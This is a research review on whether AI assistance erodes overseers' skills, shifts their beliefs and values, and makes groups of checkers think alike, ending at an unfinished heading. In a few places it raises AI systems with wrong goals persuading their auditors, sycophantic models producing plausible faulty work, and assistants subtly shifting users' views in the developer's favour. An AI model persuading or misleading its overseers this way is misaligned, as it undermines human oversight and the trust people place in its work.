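The strongest experiments involve people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) worked with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only the usual materials. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the version that gave hints than with the usual materials alone. All the students then took an exam without AI, and those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI.

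Students with the guided tutor did about as well in the exam as those with no AI. The hints prevented the harm, but the students' huge improvement in practice led to no measurable gain in knowledge. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked the three methods in the wrong order. The experiment covered particular topics in one subject, used a model that is now old, and did not test the effects of years of use. But it shows that performance with AI can be a very poor guide to what someone has learned.

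### Programmers learning a new tool

Professionals also learn on the job, and many will have to check AI's work in the field they are learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

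The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks. The paper gives the gap as 17%, which matches the averages of 50% and 67% in Anthropic's summary. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.) The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging, which involved finding what was wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them.

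They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began by asking questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
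| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Programmers who asked about concepts or asked for explanations did roughly as well as people with no AI. Those who kept asking the assistant to find the faults scored lowest, and a reviewer who hands her checking to a second model is doing something similar. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with, or may have cared more about the subject.

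The quiz also came straight after the task, so it can't show how much either group would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the loss would be larger with agents, which can produce code without the user having to work out what to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for signs of the same process in field data. It finds that newer cohorts of learners practise differently, in a way consistent with help from AI. Neither fixed differences in skill nor established users starting to use AI can explain this change, but the paper does not establish that AI caused it.

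### Giving up sooner

Solving problems unaided takes persistence as well as skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 sidebar that already had the answers, and the other group worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip a problem at any time.

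| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI use | Solved with no AI use | Skipped after AI use | Skipped with no AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass by letting it solve the problems for them. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only six of the 191 with AI, so more people with weak skills stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers used a test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to six, though six points is still noteworthy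 after only a quarter of an hour.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints. These results don't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group that never had it. Both groups had worked without help, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who choose not to use an available AI. Differences between people may also explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

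Liu and colleagues think instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. This would matter a great deal for review, because errors are often not in the first place a reviewer looks. However, their participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it, whereas a professional who skips a check may be held accountable. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect could fade within an hour. But they cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse over a longer period.

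### When help leaves something behind

Some people retain what an AI showed them when it is no longer available. Tsipursky reports on a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one firm, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and the newest agents gained the most. During outages, agents who had used it still did better than they would have without that experience, and less experienced ones had begun to write like their stronger colleagues. Outages are not a randomised test, and a good reply to a customer is easier to imitate than a good statistical judgment. But these agents may have retained some of what they saw because they read each suggestion, decided whether to send it and saw how the customer reacted.

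Other research found neither a lasting gain in skill nor a measurable loss. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once it was taken away. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. These consultants did not lose a skill, since they never had it, but an employer who has seen their results may assign them to review other people's analyses.

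### Surveys and brain recordings

Much of the public discussion rests on weaker evidence from surveys, including one of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues (2025) and another by Choudhuri and colleagues (2026). When frequent AI users report less critical thinking, the AI may have caused it, or people who dislike that kind of effort may use AI more. Lee and colleagues asked people how much effort they put in, and people can truthfully report less effort because the task has become easier. Surveys of worry are weaker still. Lenharo reports that 77% of US physicians in one survey feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI, which shows that the concern is common among doctors but not that it is justified.

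*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study of essay writing, attracted a lot of attention because it used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Only 18 of its 54 participants returned for the final session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had been writing without it used it. The recordings showed weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote with ChatGPT. This is roughly what one would expect if they were doing less of the writing, just as muscles are less active in a lift than on the stairs. It doesn't by itself show that their ability to write had declined, because researchers would need to measure that ability.

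### Finding mistakes in AI work

An overseer's most important skill is noticing when a plausible piece of AI work is wrong. Nobody has yet published a randomised study of how well people do this unaided after months of relying on AI, and some existing results are more relevant to that question than others.

A doctor performing a colonoscopy, like someone reviewing code, searches for something that usually isn't there and gets no signal when she misses it. But a faulty analysis, unlike an adenoma, often looks like good work, especially if it was written by a model trained to please its users. The puzzles and the consulting problem do include wrong AI answers that look right, but they only show that people miss these errors while the AI is there to defer to.

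Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest to testing the skill of supervising AI. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because people need these to supervise AI, and left out code writing, partly because they expect remembering syntax to matter less. A programmer who can no longer write a sorting routine from memory may still spot a faulty one. However, the debugging result comes from a secondary analysis of a small sample, and the participants had first encountered the tool an hour before. The evidence on fractions and school exams is less direct. It matters mainly because someone who has not learned a subject has little to check an answer against.

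All these studies also test whether people know less after using AI, but not whether they have learned something false from it. The biologist who dropped outliers had learned a lot from her chatbot, and some of it was false. She would have scored well on a test written by someone with the same misconception.

### A trial that could settle it

Gan and Gan propose a longitudinal study that would link records of what people do at work to repeated tests of what they can detect. A randomised version could go further. It would assign programmers who review code at several large companies to start using an AI reviewer either now or in two years, and it would include both experienced staff and new recruits.

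At the start and every six months, each person would review a batch of AI-written code without help. Some of it would contain planted errors, of which half could be slips and half could come from misconceptions that are common in AI output. Someone who has learned from AI may catch the slips but accept the misconceptions. The rest would be sound, so that we can also count false alarms. In a separate batch, an automated checker would wrongly pass some of the faulty code. If a reviewer misses errors there that she can find on her own, she is deferring to the checker.

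The trial would need more participants than the Polish study, which had 19 doctors, but the number is manageable. Suppose reviewers catch about 75% of the planted errors and each batch contains 40. Chance alone would move a person's score by about seven percentage points each time. If people's real ability also changes by about eight points for reasons unrelated to the trial, 100 reviewers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would require more reviewers, but may be necessary because colleagues share tools.

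At the end, the companies would switch the AI off for a month and test people on the first day, after a week and after four weeks. If scores recovered within days, that would suggest the problem was habit or attention, which is one way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. If scores stayed low until people had practised again, that would suggest they had lost skill. An employer can deal with habit or inattention by warning staff when an AI checker goes down, but staff who have lost skill would still review poorly during the outage, when the employer depends on them most.

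The hard part of a two-year trial would be keeping one group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though sessions lasted only about an hour. The researchers had to change recruitment platform and record participants' screens to stop it. Employers would also have to accept slower work from half their reviewers for two years, and the models would change several times before the trial ended.

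## Does ordinary use change beliefs and values, and does the change last?

A reviewer can keep all her skills and still approve the wrong things if AI has changed what she believes or considers acceptable. Researchers have looked for such changes in people who talked to an AI instructed to persuade them, people whose AI had a slant they didn't know about, and people who used AI as an ordinary helper. The evidence on ordinary help matters most, because that is how most overseers use AI most of the time, but it is also the most limited. The persuasion experiments are useful partly as a rough upper limit on the effect of ordinary use, since they measure how much a conversation changes people's views when it is meant to persuade them.

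### When the AI has instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Each model was given a position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Talking to a model for about nine minutes raised their agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no such conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. An initial shift of ten points would therefore leave about four, which is a lot for one short conversation.

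The models persuaded people mainly by giving them facts, or what looked like facts. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The same instruction made a March 2025 version of GPT-4o less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people 15.9 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation and get six or seven of them (30%) wrong, compared with about one error for the average model.

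The errors themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. But a large number of claims makes an argument both more persuasive and harder to check, which is still a problem for reviewers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and moved people's views by 8.3 points. AI moved them 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.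 Knowing more about the issue beforehand protected people only modestly, reducing the AI's lead over human persuaders from 7.0 to 5.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with the wrong goals could persuade the people who audit them. But participants in these experiments were giving opinions on British policies, not auditing, and they lost nothing if they were misled. A professional reviewer, by contrast, can run the code or open the data. Persuasion can also correct people, as it did in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, where the effect lasted. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which chatbots talked people into such theories.

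### A slant the user doesn't know about

People who know that an AI is arguing with them can discount what it says, but they have less reason to do so when it seems to be helping them with something else. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues gave people a writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The participants' writing leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a later experiment in which most participants did not notice the influence, and an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text.

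A model's slant can have a large effect even if nobody tells the model to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. Participants rated feminism before and after on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). One version of the model had instructions to hold the view "not far enough" and another to hold the view "too far", each only while its view was tenable. A control group recorded a short statement of their own opinions, without AI. Compared with that group, the first version moved people 0.96 points towards its view and the second moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The larger shift is equivalent to almost ten points on a 100-point scale, about the same as the shift produced by the models that were told to persuade.

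The two versions also argued differently. When people disagreed, the "not far enough" version responded to their stated reasons in 83% of conversations, while the "too far" version did so in only 25% and changed the subject more often. Another AI model classified the transcripts, after the researchers had compared a sample of its classifications with their own. Participants nevertheless found the two versions about equally persuasive. The difference in how they argued may have arisen because the model's training favoured one side or because, as Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge, the other side has fewer widely accepted arguments. A user who asks a model for both sides of a question may therefore get one strong case and one weak one, and can't easily tell whether the weakness lies in the position or in the model.

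People's moral views can shift too. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from fixed moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. First, 124 people judged alone whether a harmful act was acceptable in each of 20 dilemmas. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without AI.

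Right after the conversations, the people who had used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on attachment to rules than the other group, and the other group scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

Lyu and colleagues interpret this as deep internalisation. It could also be memory, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time and could have repeated answers they remembered without adopting the principles behind them. Every group used AI, so the experiment can't show how much either chatbot changed people's answers compared with answering the questions again without one. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the remaining difference between the groups very probably comes from the chatbots, unless the 34 people who dropped out have distorted it.

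A second experiment, with 274 people, did include a group without AI, and it asked about 11 new policies, such as compulsory organ donation and government surveillance. People who had used the rule-based chatbot became more attached to rules, and people more attached to rules were less willing to vote for any of the policies. The first finding comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation, and people who dislike breaking moral rules may oppose such policies for other reasons. The consequence-based chatbot made people care more about consequences, but this had no detectable effect on their views of any policy.

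### How a small bias grows

Overseers usually see a system's answers every day, so they have time to pick up its tendencies. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this kind of learning with 1,401 people. The experiment that traced a bias furthest used pictures of faces.

In the first step, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

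Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, it had almost no bias. The human bias of three percentage points grew to 15 because people's answers were also inconsistent. If a program can't predict an answer from the picture, it is right most often if it always gives the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it learned to answer "more sad" every time.

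In the last step, 50 new people did the task. They judged 150 groups alone and showed no overall bias. For each of the next 300, they gave a first answer, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. They had learned the program's bias and were applying it before they saw its answer for each group.

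Other participants saw the same program's answers but believed they came from a person, or saw human answers and believed they came from AI:

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |

People who saw human answers and knew they came from humans did not become more biased. So both the program's more biased answers and the belief that the answers came from AI contributed to the effect.

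Participants reasonably learned from the program, since nobody told them the right answers and they had grounds to think it was good at the task. This kind of learning helps when the AI is accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while working with a biased one raised their estimates. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Overseers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much a system has influenced them.

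Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, although the face experiment didn't complete the loop. They showed that people's bias passes to a program and that the program's larger bias passes to other people, but they did not train another program on those other people's answers. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted once people stopped seeing the program's answers. Participants saw the faces for only half a second, which left no time for reasoning, whereas a reviewer reading an analysis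 can at least try to reason about it.

### When the AI is only helping

In ordinary use, nobody tells the system which side to take. Hewitt and colleagues came fairly close to this in the experiment they compared with deliberative polls. They asked 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six popular models. About three-quarters discussed a policy topic and were encouraged to treat the model as a discussion partner, while the rest talked about travel. Around 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The opinions of people who talked about travel did not show the same resemblance to the polls, which covered 65 proposals, so the resemblance came from discussing the policies rather than simply from using a chatbot.

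Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, whereas talking to a chatbot left it almost unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may agree with its user more than people with opposing views would, but they didn't test this explanation.

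Half of the 12 topics, and 34 of the 65 proposals, were about rules for chatbots. Participants considered, for example, whether a chatbot should be able to give answers that some people find offensive, and whether it should use past conversations without informing the user. Conversations with AI were therefore changing people's views on how to govern AI. Few other studies have measured the loop's effect on questions that voters and regulators have to decide. The changes resembled those in a 2023 deliberative poll about chatbots, which is reassuring. But it would be hard to spot a model that made people a little more relaxed about its developer's use of their data. Hewitt and colleagues single out divergences from the polls that benefit the developer as especially worrying.

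Frantzi and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o with no assigned view. It moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", or nearly four points on a 100-point scale. They attribute this to a leaning in the model. But their control group only recorded a short statement, so part of the shift could come from spending ten minutes thinking about feminism. Neither they nor Hewitt and colleagues report following up with participants, so nobody knows how long these changes lasted.

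### A shift that was gone by the next task

Rahman and colleagues measured people twice, although the second measurement came only minutes after the first. They asked 200 Americans to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

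After these conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to obligations to others than people who had only read the summary did. This was mainly because they rated success and status as more important; they did not report caring much less about others. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, which is moderate for a chat of about ten minutes with a supposedly neutral assistant. How much people liked the assistant did not predict how much their ratings shifted. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect.

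All participants gave advice on the third dilemma without AI, and by then the groups hardly differed. The study could have missed a small remaining effect, because comparisons between groups of 50 can reliably detect only differences nearly as large as the original shift. But the estimates were close to zero, which suggests the effect had mostly faded.

This is somewhat reassuring for people who expect judgment to adapt, but less so for oversight, because an overseer often decides while the conversation is still fresh. If a manager talks through a risky plan with an assistant and approves it five minutes later, the plan remains approved even though her values may return to normal later that day. The experiment also can't show whether people would have changed their advice on the second dilemma, because the third was a new one.

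The shift that Lyu and colleagues found was still there after two weeks. Their chatbots argued consistently for one principle across 20 dilemmas, and the final test repeated those dilemmas. Rahman and colleagues used a single conversation that took no side, followed by a different problem. Rahman and colleagues also cite work by Teng and colleagues, in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments changed those judgments for two weeks. A conclusion that someone has argued for may therefore last longer than a change of emphasis, but this is only a guess because the experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

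### Five days of advice from a chatbot

Ordinary use lasts much longer than one conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. By the end, participants thought it more acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and to share intimate information with them. Acceptance rose by 0.74 points on the rating scale for sharing intimate information, 0.47 for friendship and only 0.17 for seeking advice.

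The study can't establish that using chatbots made people more accepting of them, because every participant used one. Some had a chatbot with no personal information about them, some had one that remembered earlier sessions, and some had one that drew on a survey they had filled in. No group did something else instead, such as writing about their relationships in a diary for five days. Acceptance may have risen because participants thought about the subject every day, answered the same questions twice or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Almost 10% of those who started also dropped out, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

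The differences between the groups are better evidence, since Akbulut and colleagues assigned people to them at random. After five days, both groups with personalised chatbots found it less acceptable to seek advice from chatbots than the group with the plain one did. This result is exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that a chatbot's design can affect what people consider acceptable.

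People whose chatbot drew on the survey were also more comfortable asking human experts for advice at the end than people with the plain chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues report that this comfort fell in the groups with the plain chatbot and the one with a memory, but held steady in the survey group. This difference matters more for oversight than the previous one, because an overseer who becomes reluctant to consult experts loses a source that may not share the chatbot's errors. However, the researchers asked only how comfortable people felt and did not track whom they consulted afterwards.

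### Small shifts in many people

Even a shift of four points out of 100, or of half a standard deviation for ten minutes, can matter, because ordinary help reaches far more people than any persuasion campaign. Suppose a million voters are about to decide on a law that requires outside testing of AI models. Their support for it, from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes yes. If a campaign reaches 10,000 of these voters and lowers their support by 20 points, the law loses about 2,900 votes. If all million voters use an assistant that lowers their support by one point, the law loses about 16,000.

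A small shift that everyone shares is also harder to notice. After the campaign, 990,000 people still hold their old opinions and can argue with the 10,000 who changed theirs. If everyone has moved by one point, a voter who compares opinions with her friends finds that they agree as much as before. Pollsters might see the average fall, but public opinion drifts for many reasons, and they would have trouble identifying this one.

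All this assumes that assistants push people in the same direction, as they mostly did in the experiments. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the effects of their six models, and the three models that Rahman and colleagues tested moved people's values in nearly the same direction. If that is typical, switching to a competitor's product offers little protection. However, real users ask about different things in different ways, and an assistant that agreed with each of them would push them apart without moving the average. A shared shift can also be an improvement, for example if a million people each became slightly better informed about the law.

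A shift can matter even if it fades quickly, because people keep going back to their assistants. Suppose each day's use adds one point, and half of the accumulated shift disappears before the next day. Just after each use, the shift settles at 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 points. It stays there while the person keeps using the assistant and is almost gone a week after she stops. If 90% survives from one day to the next, the shift settles at ten points and takes weeks to fade. In practice, each conversation probably adds less once the user is close to the model's view. How worried people should be depends heavily on how much of a shift survives from day to day under ordinary use, which none of these experiments measured.

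### A trial long enough to settle it

A decisive trial would follow people for at least a year and compare those who use an assistant for everyday tasks with those who don't. Before it began, the researchers would question the assistant and list the subjects on which it is reliably right, is reliably wrong, or leans to one side on a matter of values. They would ask all participants the same questions at the start and every three months. If the users' answers moved towards the assistant's mistakes as well as its correct answers, the researchers would know that people were absorbing both, and in what proportion. The trial would rely on mistakes the assistant already makes, so nobody would have to teach participants anything false on purpose.

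At the end of the year, the users would stop using the assistant, and the researchers would test everyone again after a week, a month and six months. This would show whether any shift in the users' beliefs lasts after they stop.

The researchers need a group that uses little or no AI. Assigning people to different assistants would be easier, but if all the assistants moved people three points in the same direction, the groups would look identical and the trial would detect no effect. The researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI and give a random half of them free access and some training. The other half would still read AI-written text and talk to friends who use chatbots, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect.

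The sample would have to be large, because the effects may be small. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and people's opinions at the start correlate at 0.7 with their opinions a year later. A study would then need about 5,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift, or about 1,250 for a two-point shift. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far more people than that for their persuasion experiments, but they needed each person for minutes instead of a year.

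Opinion ratings are not enough to measure effects on oversight, since someone's view of a tax may shift without affecting how she checks anything. Participants should also judge samples of AI work, some containing the assistant's known mistakes and others requiring a decision about acceptable risk. Finally, the researchers should show everyone good evidence against the false beliefs on their list and record who changes their mind. If users of the assistant correct themselves as readily as everyone else, they have picked up errors but are not locked in. If they resist the evidence more and cite the assistant's agreement as their reason, that would be evidence in real people of the double counting that Qiu and colleagues describe.

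## Are people coming to think alike, and what does that cost a group of checkers?

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of what different people write, think or conclude. It matters for oversight because a second reviewer adds little if she misses the same things as the first. Assistants can push everyone's opinions in the same direction without making people more alike. That happened in the values experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where people's values and advice did not detectably converge.

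### How researchers measure likeness

Most studies compare texts. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average distance between pairs of embeddings then measures the variety of the texts. A simpler method sorts answers into categories and calculates how often two random people would give answers in different categories. Studies of science often measure the range of topics a batch of papers covers.

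Similar wording does not always mean similar thinking. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million papers and found that the wording of biomedical ones seemed to converge quickly after 2022. Much of the convergence came from text that journals had standardised, such as licensing notices and statements of who did what. Once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases, the trend in scientific terms was much closer to flat.

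People can also use the same word for different ideas. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) warns that embeddings may miss differences that a human reader would notice.

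Agreement among checkers harms oversight when they agree on a mistake, so even a perfect measure of variety would not capture quite what overseers need. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes a spread of estimates from errors that are only weakly correlated. Suppose a bridge can safely carry 40 tonnes, and five engineers put the limit at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Their answers vary widely, but all five would let an overloaded lorry cross. If they had all answered 40, their agreement would have done no harm.

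### Better stories that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment on homogenisation, by Doshi and Hauser (2024), stories that people wrote with AI help were rated more creative but were more alike than stories written without it, as *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) recounts. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people's ideas were also more alike when they brainstormed with ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, puts the average loss of variety at 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but it comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 participants, and the confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

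In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) studied how the loss of diversity grows as more people use the same AI. One of their eight tasks was to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People suggested that an artist was erasing an illusion, a cloud was drifting past, or aliens were draining the stars' energy. The AI model suggested a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

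The researchers collected 50 answers to each task under each of several arrangements. In some, people worked alone, edited an AI draft or had the AI finish their own draft. In another, the AI did everything, as if users had copied its answer. The more people used AI, the higher human raters scored the average answer and the less the answers varied. Answers varied least with copying and more with editing or drafting, though still less than when people worked without AI. They also varied more when people could discuss their ideas back and forth with the AI, and when the AI drew on a mixture of models and personas.

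If a fraction *x* of people use the AI, then

variety = (1 − x)² × variety among people working alone + x² × variety among AI users + 2x(1 − x) × average difference between the two groups.

The three terms cover the possible pairs of people: neither uses AI, both do, or only one does. Suppose variety is 0.60 among people working alone and 0.30 among AI users, and the average difference between a user and a non-user is 0.65. Overall variety is still 0.60 when a fifth of people use AI, because their answers are unlike everyone else's. It drops to 0.55 when half do, then falls much faster, to 0.30 when everyone does. In an example like this, a study done while few people use AI would find no drop in overall variety.

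This may help explain why some experiments find no loss. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing other people's ideas, sometimes mixed with AI ideas. The AI ideas made the participants' own ideas more varied but did not change their average creativity. Participants only read the AI's ideas and did not work with an assistant. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), which extends Doshi and Hauser's work, supports a related explanation, that people converge when they all get suggestions from one narrow source.

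Switching to another company's model may not bring in many different ideas, since Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which different models gave similar answers to creative tasks. They also cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. If that finding holds up, people who practise with the same assistant could keep some of its habits when they review work without it.

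### Style, speech and point of view

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence on language, perspective and reasoning. Much of the direct evidence concerns language. The paper cites work showing that writing styles have become less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals. It also cites work showing that college application essays written by AI vary less than human ones and mostly resemble those of affluent applicants. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which AI moved non-Western users' writing towards Western norms unless the users prompted it not to.

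Xie and Alanwar cite research showing that words ChatGPT favours also became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech within two years of its release. Speech is better evidence of influence on people than writing is, because written sentences may have been pasted from a chatbot. People may also pick up these words from colleagues, so the influence can reach those who never use a chatbot.

A shared vocabulary is weak evidence of shared beliefs, and it can change quickly. In the papers Bekkerman and colleagues studied, "delve" was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Of the 14,484 common words they tracked, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, though mathematical writing hardly changed.

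Sourati and colleagues write that models tend to express mainstream Western views. When asked to imitate a particular group, a model may capture the group's average opinion but miss how much its members disagree. This is evidence about what models write, and people may read it without adopting its views. Sourati and colleagues also suggest that the step-by-step style of AI explanations may discourage more intuitive ways of solving problems. That would matter for reviewing, because experienced reviewers often suspect a result is wrong before they can explain why.

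### Have scientists narrowed their topics?

Scientists leave a public record of what they study, which makes science a good place to look for convergence. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Batches of the AI papers typically covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, so they had little personal reason to stop using it.

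Hao and colleagues found that research using AI was concentrated in topics with plentiful data. Most of the papers used older kinds of machine learning, such as programs that learn to classify images. Scientists who use a method that needs a lot of data will move toward topics that have it, whether or not the method changes how they think, so the result is weak evidence about scientists who ask a chatbot for ideas.

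Two studies of the years since ChatGPT appeared found little sign that research is narrowing. Bekkerman and colleagues found no change in the variety of topics in physics and mathematics. Computer science has been narrowing since 2015, but if anything the narrowing has slowed slightly since 2021. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022.

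Zheng and colleagues found that papers became less concentrated in a small set of topics, and that scientists who published outside their own field spread more evenly over other fields, so they were not all moving into the same few fashionable ones. Authors whose writing showed more signs of AI help explored more than others. They had already done so before ChatGPT, and although the gap then widened, Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

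So far, chatbots do not seem to have narrowed what scientists study. But people can share errors while working on different topics. One biologist may study malaria and another breast cancer, and both may have learned from a chatbot to drop outliers after seeing the results. Their papers would count as diverse, but neither biologist would catch the other's mistake.

### What shared errors cost

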